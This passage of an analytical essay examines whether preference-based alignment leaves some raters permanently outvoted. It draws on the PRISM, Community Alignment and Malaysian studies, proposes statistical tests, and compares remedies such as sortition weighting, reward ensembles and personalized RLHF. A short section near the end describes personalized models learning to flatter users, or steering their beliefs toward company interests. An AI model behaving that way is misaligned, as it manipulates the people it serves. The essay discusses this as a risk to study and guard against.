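In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) covered more countries and more contentious subjects. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and asked each to hold six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about their own values and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a scale from 1 to 100. An identifier links every rating to a profile of the participant.

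Before the conversations, participants rated how much they cared about various qualities in a model. They largely agreed about factuality, fluency and helpfulness, which averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100. People therefore seem to share an interest in correct, readable answers, as Guinier's assumption of common interests would require. But they disagreed about how much it mattered that a model reflect their own values, with ratings that averaged 54 and were spread across the scale.

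The models' rankings also changed by region. A small model from the French company Mistral rose seven places among participants in Africa, and a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia. However, Kirk and colleagues found that rankings varied a great deal between random groups of 100 people, so chance may explain part of the regional differences.

In the American sample, people chose the most popular model's answer only 45% of the time, compared with about 25% if they had chosen among four answers at random. So whichever model a developer picked for everyone, more than half of the choices would have gone against it. That is a larger share than a 12% minority, but these losses could rotate among all the participants instead of always falling on the same people.

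Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting 100 people pick one model for everyone. When all 100 were white Americans, non-white participants did worse than when the panel was representative. The population as a whole did slightly better on average, so a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the all-white panel.

PRISM can't show whether the same people are outvoted each time. Participants wrote their own prompts and almost never judged the same answers, so there are very few shared choices on which to identify a majority. Seven religious and seven non-religious participants did open with nearly identical questions about whether God exists, and their preferences still differed, but they may have seen different replies. All the participants also spoke English, and the sample leaned white, Western and educated, so it provides little evidence about small cultural communities.

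### Choices that leave out an answer

A rater can also lose out because nobody offers the answer she wants. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people want comfort that draws on their faith, and others want a secular reply. If all four answers are secular, a religious rater has to choose one of them, and anyone who later reads the record will mistake her choice for agreement with the raters who wanted a secular reply.

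This seems to happen often. When models wrote four answers to a request in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30% contained a security-minded one. Asking for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%, so the models could write such answers but usually didn't unless prompted.

Zhang and colleagues used this method to build a dataset, Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the same five countries, and two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Unlike PRISM, it includes 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged. For 44% of comparisons, the rater also explained her choice in writing.

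The people who contributed to Community Alignment are less typical of their countries than those in the survey. Zhang and colleagues' sample differed considerably from their demographic targets, so they also built balanced subsets with 2,215 people in total. Participants had to know some English because the instructions were in English. This probably excluded many people from communities with little contact with English, including some who differ most from the usual raters.

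### The Malaysian study

In a 2024 poll of young Malaysians by the Merdeka Center, a local polling organisation, 49% supported privileges for the Bumiputera, a category that covers Malays and indigenous peoples, and 48% preferred equal treatment. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia wanted equal treatment. Large groups can therefore differ sharply on a political question, although about a quarter of Malay respondents did not side with the majority of their group.

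Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, cite this poll as background to their study of chatbot answers. They collected posts and transcripts from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts, identified recurring topics, and used a language model to turn them into prompts about matters such as religion, language and working life. Versions of DeepSeek, GPT-5 and Gemini then each wrote one answer to every prompt.

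The researchers selected 44 of the 53 people who registered, and 20 remained after they filtered the data. Nine of the 20 were Chinese, five Malay and two Indian, and four belonged to indigenous peoples of Sabah and Sarawak, the two states of East Malaysia. Fifteen were women. Participants marked each answer as acceptable or unacceptable in a Malaysian context and gave a short reason. They could accept all three answers, some or none.

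The researchers began with 371 prompts and kept 107 that made sense and had complete judgments from three people. This gave 321 "preference events", each consisting of one person's verdicts on the three answers to one prompt. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), two or more answers had majority support, meaning that at least two of the three participants accepted each one. On those prompts, keeping only the most accepted answer would discard at least one other with majority support. Twenty-one prompts had a single answer with majority support, and one had none.

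Discarding a second acceptable answer is different from overruling a minority. On a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted a practical answer about corporate life, and two also accepted one about language and national identity. Keeping only the practical answer would lose a point of view that people valued, but nobody would receive a reply they reject.

The published totals allow a rough count of how often a participant rejected the winning answer but would have accepted another. The winning answers received 286 of a possible 321 acceptances, so participants rejected the winner 35 times. In six of those cases they rejected all three answers, so no other winner would have pleased them. The remaining 29 cases, or 9% of the 321, are a much closer measure of being outvoted than the 79%.

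The 79% also reflects how readily participants accepted answers. They approved 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If each participant had decided independently, with no shared point of view, and accepted the first, second and third answers at the observed rates, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The 79% therefore can't show that cultural groups hold distinct, coherent views.

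Participants' written reasons are better evidence of that. One prompt concerned a village proverb, and two participants accepted an answer describing it as a gentle invitation rather than a personal insult. But the researchers selected such examples as illustrations, and a few illustrations don't show how common these cases are.

Chua and colleagues also argue that picking a single winner distorts which answers look popular. The first answer won on 57 prompts, the second on 36 and the third on 14, although each had majority support on 73 to 80 prompts. But two or more answers tied for first place on 44 prompts. If ties went to whichever answer was listed first, that could explain much of the first answer's lead.

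The study had 20 participants, so it can't estimate what Malaysians want, as Chua and colleagues acknowledge. It also can't show which groups lose. The researchers assigned people to prompts at random, so three participants from the peninsula might have judged a prompt about Sabah. Chua and colleagues think this makes 79% a low estimate. They may be right, but random assignment also means the people with the strongest reason to object to an answer often didn't see it.

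### Predicting people who disagree

Researchers can also look for lasting disagreement by trying to predict it. If a rater's earlier choices predict when she will disagree with the majority on new prompts, her disagreement isn't random.

Gârbacea reports that models predict minority raters' preferences poorly even when they predict the majority's well, citing Fleisig and colleagues (2023) and Jiang and colleagues (2025). This doesn't establish that the minority's preferences are stable, because a model that has learned mainly from majority choices will fail on dissenters whether their dissent is steady or accidental. A better test would be to give the model each rater's earlier choices and check whether its predictions for dissenters improve. Researchers would need to rule out careless habits, such as always picking the longest answer, because these could also improve the predictions.

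*Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Pang and Kawahara, 2025) models majority and minority users separately. It uses 1,300 conversations in which one person sought emotional support from another and rated the supporter's messages from one to five stars. Users who gave four or five stars more than 60% of the time counted as the majority, and the rest, in 18.6% of conversations, as the minority.

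Since a real system would not have these labels, Fu and colleagues also sorted users by expectation–maximization, as Chakraborty and colleagues had done with simulated raters. The method assigned each user to whichever of two language models gave that user's conversations a higher probability. Fu and colleagues then used the two models to guide the training of a final model that predicts satisfaction. They report that its predictions improved, particularly for underrepresented users.

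But this minority consists of less satisfied users, who don't necessarily want anything different from the majority. Some may have had an unhelpful supporter. Both groups gave high ratings more often to messages about feelings than to questions, information and advice (94% against 91% in the majority, and 44% against 33% in the minority). If each group had voted for the kind of message it rated higher, the minority would have been on the winning side.

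### A test for permanence

A direct test would count how often each rater disagrees with the majority. Each rater must judge many prompts, and many people must judge the same answers to each prompt. For every contested prompt, the researcher finds the answer that most of the other raters chose and records whether this rater chose a different one.

Suppose each rater loses 12% of 100 contested prompts, and each loss is an independent matter of chance. Raters' loss rates will then vary a little, with a standard deviation of

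$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12\times 0.88}{100}}\approx 0.032,$$

or about 3.2 percentage points. Somebody who loses 40 times is more than eight standard deviations above the average, and chance would produce a result that extreme about once in a trillion raters.

The researcher doesn't have to find such a striking individual, because the spread across the whole pool is informative too. If raters have different underlying loss rates, with average p and variance τ², then after n prompts the expected variance of the observed loss rates is

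$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\tau^2.$$

The first part is chance, and the second reflects lasting differences between people. If losses are spread among raters at random, τ² is zero and the standard deviation stays at 3.2 points. If 12 raters in 100 lose 60 times each and the others lose five or six times, the standard deviation rises to about 18 points.

Real prompts don't all split 88 to 12, but a researcher can allow for this by shuffling the data. She keeps the number of dissenters on each prompt, reassigns the dissent at random among the people who judged it, and recalculates everyone's loss rate. Several thousand shuffles show how much spread in loss rates chance would produce with these prompts and raters. A larger spread in the real data would mean that some people lose repeatedly.

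### Telling dissent from carelessness

Careless raters also lose repeatedly. Someone who picks between two answers at random will go against the majority about half the time, however lopsided the vote. A rater who clicks at random on three-quarters of the prompts and loses 12% of the rest, like everyone else, will lose about 40% overall, the same as an attentive rater who disagrees with the majority on 40 prompts out of 100.

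A loss rate well above 50% on two-answer prompts is harder to attribute to random clicking, which would produce a rate of about 50%. But many real dissenters will share enough of the majority's tastes to stay below that level.

Repeating some prompts would separate the two kinds of rater. If the researcher repeats the 40 prompts on which a rater dissented, an attentive rater with steady tastes should dissent again on nearly all of them. The careless rater should dissent on only about 16, because she has a 40% chance of dissenting each time. Ten repetitions might be enough, since the careless rater would have only about one chance in 600 of dissenting on nine or more. The researcher should also swap the order of the answers, to catch people who always pick the first, and wait some time before repeating prompts, because people may remember their earlier choices.

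Attention checks can remove some careless raters without removing dissenters. In Community Alignment, the prompt for a check might be a request for a school science essay, and the answers might be an essay, a recipe, a joke and text about booking a cruise. Anyone who reads the answers can pass, whatever their tastes. This is fairer than OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT, which tested whether people agreed with the developers.

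Researchers on the same project also reviewed raters' written explanations and removed people who repeatedly wrote poor ones. The explanations had to be in English, even from people who rated answers in Hindi or Portuguese, so the review may have excluded some careful raters who write English badly. In total, they removed more than 350 people for failing several quality checks.

### What the existing records allow

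None of these studies reports testing whether individual raters lose more often than chance would predict. Someone may have run such a test on other data, but the obvious public records to use vary widely in how well they suit it.

| | Kirk and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Chua and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | PRISM | Community Alignment | Malaysian study |
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 | 20 |
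| Conversations or prompts per person | 6 (median) | 26 (median) | about 16 (average) |
| Prompts that several people judged | hardly any | 2,582, with at least ten people each | 107, with three people each |

The Malaysian study comes closest to reporting individual results. Chua and colleagues calculated the share of each participant's accepted answers that also had majority support. These shares ranged from 71% to 100%. They used them to check whether people who accepted many answers were indiscriminate, and found no sign that they were. They did not test whether chance could explain the spread.

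A rough calculation suggests that it is not unusual. An answer that a participant accepted needed agreement from only one of the other two, so if people judged independently, the average share would be about 88%. If 20 people each accepted about 31 answers, their shares would typically range from 77% to 99%. The actual range is slightly wider, but shares would vary more for participants who judged fewer prompts. The measure also excludes answers that a participant rejected and the others accepted, which matter most to an outvoted person.

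Community Alignment could support a real test for permanent minorities, with some limits. The median rater made 67 comparisons, but raters wrote every prompt after the opening one, so she can have judged at most 26 shared prompts. She also chose among four answers, so even raters with ordinary tastes will often miss the most popular one. If every rater had a 50% chance of missing it on each of 26 shared prompts, four or five of the 3,603 raters would miss it at least 21 times. Finding a few such raters would therefore not show that permanent minorities exist, and the test would have to rely on how the number of misses varies across all raters.

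If the spread were too wide to be due to chance, researchers could use raters' backgrounds to check whether the frequent losers came from the same communities. But the shared prompts may hide the most serious cases. The researchers who generated these prompts with a model told it to avoid politics, health, human rights and other subjects. People could appear to be a rotating minority on travel tips and professional emails while losing every time on the excluded subjects.

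## Trials of methods that give outvoted users a share

Researchers have started testing remedies without first establishing how common permanent minorities are. Some remedies change whose choices count in training, some change how often each view prevails, and some give different users different answers. They can be compared on a single prompt for which 88 of 100 users prefer a standard-language answer (A) and 12 prefer a dialect answer (B).

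### Choosing raters by lot

Citizens' assemblies often choose their members by sortition, a lottery with quotas that make the assembly resemble the population. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) applies sortition to raters in three steps.

1. **Set quotas.** The panel must roughly match American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age.
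2. **Design the lottery.** Many panels meet the quotas. The algorithm looks for the lottery over them that gives the least likely rater the highest possible chance of selection, then does the same for the next least likely, and so on.
3. **Use the lottery.** The "hard" version draws one panel and trains only on its members' choices. The "soft" version keeps everybody's choices but weights each rater by her chance of selection.

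In both versions, a rater who made many comparisons gets no extra weight for them. If L_i is the average training loss on rater i's choices, q_i her chance of selection and k the size of the panel, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{panels}}\Big[\tfrac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in\text{panel}}L_i\Big]=\tfrac{1}{k}\sum_i q_i L_i .$$

The left side is the hard version's loss, averaged over all the panels it might draw, and the right side is the soft version's loss. On average, the two versions therefore minimise the same quantity.

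Sana and colleagues tested both on PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people from 75 countries. They used 57,750 pairs of answers from 1,394 raters, and the 145 raters in the hard panel supplied 5,737 of those pairs. They trained Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with DPO, then asked them 3,000 questions based on 75 rules for AI behaviour. About 1,000 Americans, recruited to be broadly representative, had proposed and voted on the rules in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 ranked the answers. For the largest model, the hard panel's version beat the version trained on all raters without weights in 61.8% of comparisons, and the soft version beat that same unweighted version in 52.0%.

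Oddly, two methods with the same average target had very different results. Repetition is one possible explanation. All the models received the same number of training updates, so the hard panel's model was trained on each of its pairs about 20 times, while the models using the full data were trained on theirs about twice. A model trained on PRISM's own representative American sample went through its pairs about 12 times, and its result fell in between. Sana and colleagues shortened training on the two small sets until those models had changed about as much as the others, and the ranking stayed the same. This counts against repetition as the explanation, but the researchers drew only one panel, which may have been a lucky draw. The soft version offers a cleaner comparison, and its gain was two points. Even that gain could come partly from giving every rater equal weight, which was not done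 in training the unweighted model.

Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States. The panel met its American quotas largely with people from elsewhere, including 27 from Britain.

Weighting raters to match the user population can change the result for a group that is underrepresented in the rater pool. Suppose dialect speakers are 12% of users but 3% of raters, they all choose B over A, and the other raters split 52 to 48 in favour of A. Without weighting, A wins with 50.4% of the choices. If the dialect speakers count as 12%, A's share falls to 45.8% and B wins. But if all the other raters choose A, weighting only reduces A's share from 97% to 88%, and B still loses.

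Sana and colleagues present their method as a remedy for biased participation and say they do not try to solve the general problem of combining preferences. The trial measured agreement with rules that a cross-section of Americans had voted for, so it can't show whether any small group was better off. No quota covered dialect. A group that makes up 12% of the population is guaranteed about 17 seats on a panel of 145 only if there is a quota for it.

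### Several reward models in proportion

A model could instead give A 88% of the time and B 12%. Halpern and colleagues work towards this with an ensemble, a weighted set of reward models. They call an ensemble pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward models that score one answer higher equals the share of raters who prefer that answer. In the example, two reward models would be enough, one that scores A higher, with a weight of 0.88, and one that scores B higher, with a weight of 0.12.

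Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt, so they build an approximate one step by step.

1. Train a reward model to predict the share of raters who chose each answer, and not just the winner.
2. Subtract the ensemble's prediction from the raters' actual share, and train another reward model on what is left over.
3. Reset all the weights to make the average squared error as small as possible, then return to step 2.

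This method needs several judgments of each pair of responses but no record of who made them. Halpern and colleagues tried it on four public datasets, one of which used scores from models in place of human raters. In every dataset, two to four reward models matched the share of raters who preferred each response better than any single reward model that always sides with the majority could. The gains tapered off at around six models.

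That is a fairly easy benchmark, since an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model can already predict an 88 to 12 split. The split becomes a near-certainty during policy training. Training one policy for each reward model in an ensemble could prevent this, but Halpern and colleagues did not do so. They generated 100 answers to each of 50 prompts and found that the reward models ranked the answers differently.

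They suggest three ways to use the finished policies. A system could show the user several answers or a merged one, choose the policy that best fits the user's declared preference, or draw a policy at random according to the weights. Drawing at random gives the 88 to 12 split. Choosing by declared preference may disappoint dialect speakers, because the ensemble never learns which choices came from the same people. One of its reward models might match dialect speakers' preferences on one prompt and an unrelated minority's on the next.

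Halpern and colleagues also prove that an ensemble can drop extreme reward models and stay nearly calibrated. They measure extremeness by how often a reward model disagrees with a randomly chosen rater. If a 12% minority opposed the majority on every pair, its reward model would disagree with a random rater 88% of the time, against 12% for the majority's. A developer who relied on this result to prune the ensemble could therefore remove the reward model of the minority that the ensemble was meant to represent. This did not happen in the trial, because the fitting procedure described above has no pruning step.

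### One policy with more variety

Slocum and colleagues seek proportional answers from a single policy. In ordinary training, the penalty for moving away from the starting model does two jobs. It keeps the policy's answers plausible by the starting model's standards, and it keeps them varied. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each job its own setting. With β for resemblance to the starting model and λ for variety, the ideal policy is

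$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\beta/\lambda}\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

Setting λ equal to β gives ordinary RLHF or DPO. With λ at 1, the policy reproduces the raters' split, apart from any remaining influence from the starting model.

Ordinary training with β at 1 also does this, but only if the starting model gave both answers equally often. If the starting odds of a dialect answer are one to a million, this training lowers them to about one to seven million, because the starting model keeps its full influence. From the same starting odds, the formula with λ at 1 and β at 0.1 gives a dialect answer about 3% of the time. A real training run might never reach that share, since a policy can hardly learn from answers it almost never produces.

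In the main trial, Slocum and colleagues trained a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's public preference data. They compared their method with the usual way of getting variety, which is to raise the "temperature" of a finished model so that it picks each word more randomly. Their method offered a better trade-off between quality and variety than temperature alone in all nine pairings of three quality measures with three variety measures. Given 128 attempts, a model trained with their method solved 10% more hard school mathematics problems than one trained with ordinary DPO, but ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems.

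Quality fell as λ rose, and they found the method worked best somewhere between ordinary training and full proportionality. That compromise could leave a 12% minority with very few of the answers it prefers. One of their examples sets λ at twice β, or 0.2. At that setting the formula gives the minority's answer about once in 21,000 replies, and even at λ = 0.5 it does so less than 2% of the time. They also measured variety of any kind, such as different names in a story, rather than whether a particular group got answers it liked.

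Some methods randomise without giving a minority any share. The rule behind Nash learning from human feedback, called a maximal lottery, mixes answers when majority preferences form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. But if one answer beats every other by a majority, the rule gives it all the probability, as Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey. When users split 88 to 12 between two answers, the rule therefore always picks the one the larger group prefers.

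### Learning what each user wants

Personalized RLHF, the method that Li and colleagues propose, gives the policy a list of numbers describing the user along with the prompt. In one version, the list is the sum of a part that all users share and a personal part. In another, it is a mixture of a few typical users, and each person has her own mixture. Training adjusts the lists and the policy together, and minimises

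$$a\,L_{\text{personal}}+(1-a)\,L_{\text{generic}}.$$

Both terms are DPO losses on the same choices. The first attributes each choice to the user who made it, and the second attributes every choice to a generic user. The second term gives the policy a default for users who were not in the training data.

In their first trial, Li and colleagues took ten people's comparisons of Reddit post summaries and relabelled them so that seven people always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. The trained policy wrote long summaries for the seven and nothing for the three. Li and colleagues count the empty summaries as a success, since they are the best possible answer for someone who always prefers the shorter text. The result shows that personalization can give a 30% minority outputs that fit its own preference instead of the majority's. But a real person who picks the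 shorter of two summaries still wants a summary, and the policy could not learn from these choices how short was too short.

In a second trial, with six simulated users, the personalized policy beat ordinary DPO in 91% of comparisons on average. It won 70% of comparisons against a model given a description of each user's preference.

The trial on PRISM used real people's choices, with GPT-4o as the judge. Three versions of the method scored 62% to 66% against ordinary DPO on 76 replies to 20 people. Li and colleagues counted each tie as a win for both sides, so evenly matched methods would each score above 50% if there were any ties. A version that learned only from choices, without the participants' written profiles, scored 51% with the same 20 people and may have lost more often than it won. A larger test, with 70 people and 256 replies, provides better evidence, and there the same version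 scored 65%.

A new user who supplies no description gets a generic reply. Li and colleagues found that these replies resembled those of ordinary DPO, so a dialect speaker is still outvoted at first.

Much of the later work tries to shorten that wait. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) infers a hidden description of the user from a few labelled comparisons. Other methods give each user weights on a few shared traits, as Mukherjee and colleagues did for groups, so the system has to learn only those weights from a newcomer's choices. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses this approach to separate the tastes that users share from those that differ. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) report inferring a user's tastes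 from ten responses. Human evaluators in their study preferred the personalized answers to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time.

Researchers also disagree about where to store what a system learns about each user. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) describes options ranging from training a separate reward model for each user to retrieving relevant past choices and adding them to the prompt. The prompt is the simplest place, but *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) argues for training the reward model further at the time of use to better capture the user's preferences. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trains the policy itself to behave differently for each inferred type of user, in order to counter the majority's influence.

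### The rules compared on one prompt

The table applies these rules to the 88 users who prefer A and the 12 who prefer B. It assumes that an answer satisfies only the people who prefer it, and that a system answering by group guesses the user's group correctly 95% of the time. The row for an even split shows what maximin would do if both groups' preferences were equally strong.

| Rule | Majority satisfied | Minority satisfied | All users satisfied |
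|---|---|---|---|
| One answer for everyone | 100% | 0% | 88% |
| Answers sampled 88 to 12 | 88% | 12% | 78.9% |
| Answers sampled 50 to 50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Answers by guessed group | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Correcting the rater pool leaves this prompt in the first row. Sampling helps the minority a little but hurts the majority more. Giving each group its own answer does better on average than giving everyone the same answer when the guess about a user's group is right more than 88% of the time.

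That threshold equals the majority's share, so it rises as the minority shrinks. For a 1% minority, guesses would have to be right more than 99% of the time to raise the average. Guesses that were right 95% of the time would raise the minority's satisfaction from 0% to 95% but lower the average from 99% to 95%. Gârbacea describes personalization as serving minorities better without making anyone else worse off, which holds only if the system almost never mistakes a majority user for a minority one.

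An overall accuracy of 95% can also conceal a poor result for the minority. A system that recognised every majority user and only 58% of minority users would have the same overall accuracy. A developer would need to report the accuracy for each group separately.

A user's group is easier to guess from their choices when the groups' tastes differ more. If dialect speakers choose the dialect answer nine times in ten and everyone else does so one time in ten, three choices are enough to identify either kind of user about 97% of the time. If the rates are six in ten and four in ten, it takes about 65 choices to reach 95%.

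None of these papers compares its method with Guinier's remedies, so this comparison is an interpretation. Sampling resembles taking turns, except that chance decides whose turn it is. Guinier's family knows that if they watch the older children's film tonight, they will play video games tomorrow. With sampling, a dialect speaker who has a 12% chance of getting her preferred answer each time has a 28% chance of never getting it in ten requests.

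Giving each group its own answers resembles drawing separate districts, but methods that learn from users' choices can group people who live far apart. Such groups are closer to the voluntary ones Guinier wanted.

None of these trials used anything like cumulative voting, which lets a minority concentrate its votes on what it cares about most. Sana and colleagues had nearly the data needed, since PRISM participants scored answers from 1 to 100. But they reduced the scores to plain preferences, so a gap of one point counted as much as a gap of ninety. Suppose each of 100 raters had 100 points to spread over 100 contested prompts. If the 88 in the majority spread their points evenly, the 12 in the minority could win up to 13 prompts by putting all their points on those. This might suit a single public model better than sampling does, though raters would need to see all the prompts before assigning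 points.

### Guessing who the user is

If the system's guesses are right 95% of the time, 28% of the people who receive dialect replies would be majority users it had misclassified. For a 1% minority, the figure would be 84%. Some of these users would only be puzzled, but others might reasonably take an uninvited reply in dialect as a comment on their race or class. The earlier tests with dialect speakers suggest that even correct guesses can offend.

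One reply is to learn a user's tastes from her own choices and ignore her demographic group. Halpern and colleagues point out that raters who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, so learning from individual choices should also be more accurate. The privacy problem remains. Gârbacea warns that a system can infer political views, health or sexual orientation from innocuous-looking preferences. She proposes that users be able to see, correct and delete what a system has inferred about them, and that the system ask them when its inferences are uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a method that infers a range of likely weights for a new user. A system would need this kind of estimate to decide when to ask.

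Asking users is probably the best approach for something as simple as dialect. With a setting that says "reply in my dialect", the model doesn't have to guess, and a user who never touches the setting is no worse off than now. Asking works less well for tastes that people can't easily put into words.

The methods that avoid this objection also give the minority less. Soft Preference Learning and pairwise calibration need no information about anyone, but in the example they satisfy a dialect speaker at most 12% of the time, unless she picks a policy herself. Sortition needs raters' demographic details but no information about users.

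### Flattery and isolation

A single reward model learns to favour flattery only if enough raters reward it, so a user who rewards flattery is protected when most raters dislike it and outvote her. A personalized reward model can learn to favour it from her ratings alone. Gârbacea also worries that a system that knows users' beliefs could feed them only views they agree with, or gradually shift their wishes towards whatever suits the company.

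She responds by proposing limits on what a system may adapt. It could change its tone or level of detail while still presenting views the user doesn't share. She adds that a shared model is also risky, citing research in which extensive use of language models was followed by a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. That finding suggests that a shared model can reduce the range of opinions people express, but it doesn't show that personalization would do less harm. Halpern and colleagues prefer a small ensemble partly because a few shared viewpoints are less likely to create echo chambers than a separate model for everyone.

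The objection applies much more strongly to opinions than to dialect, because two people can read the same facts in different dialects without becoming more isolated.

### Groups too small to learn from

*P-GenRM* (2026) names sparse feedback from new users and noise in what a system infers as the two main difficulties of personalization. The available data makes both hard to study. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) tests its method on 1,287 PRISM users with about six conversations each, and on 40 people who each judged about 3,750 pairs of summaries. Six conversations about unrelated subjects may contain no choice that bears on dialect, and a group of 40 people is unlikely to include several members of a small community.

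The usual reply is that a system can use some users' choices to learn about others. P-GenRM groups users into prototypes, and shared traits let a system apply what it learned from earlier users to a new one. But no set of weights can express a taste that the traits don't cover. If the system learned the traits from hardly any dialect speakers, none may concern dialect, and a new dialect speaker could make hundreds of choices without the system learning what they have in common.

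Personalization therefore still depends on who the raters were. Recruiting or reweighting raters does little for a minority that is already represented in proportion to its size and faces a united majority, but it may make a later, personalized system work for that minority. A developer would then want dialect speakers to make up a larger share of the raters than of the population, because the aim is to learn their preferences rather than to hold a fair vote.

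### When there can be only one answer

If 12% of raters believed a dangerous dose of a medicine was safe, a model that sampled answers in proportion to raters' views would recommend that dose 12% of the time, and a personalized model would recommend it to the people who already believed it was safe. Gârbacea therefore proposes different rules for a model's behaviour depending on its effects. She would let models adapt style, tone, format and language freely, require safeguards for subjects that involve values, and keep factual accuracy and protection from harm the same for everyone.

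For highly contested subjects, Halpern and colleagues often prefer a neutral answer or a refusal over any kind of proportional sampling. They concede that an answer that looks neutral can still have a hidden slant. A minority that objects to the slant is again left without a share, because everyone receives the same text. It can gain only from a better count of raters, a compromise that both groups accept, or some form of turn-taking across many texts.

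Someone also has to decide which questions belong in which category. Gârbacea suggests deciding this through open deliberation and letting people challenge the decisions. Otherwise, the majority's habits may determine the categories without anyone noticing. For example, raters who speak only the standard language may see dialect spelling as a mistake. A developer who relies on them would then classify it as a question of accuracy, where no user's preference counts.
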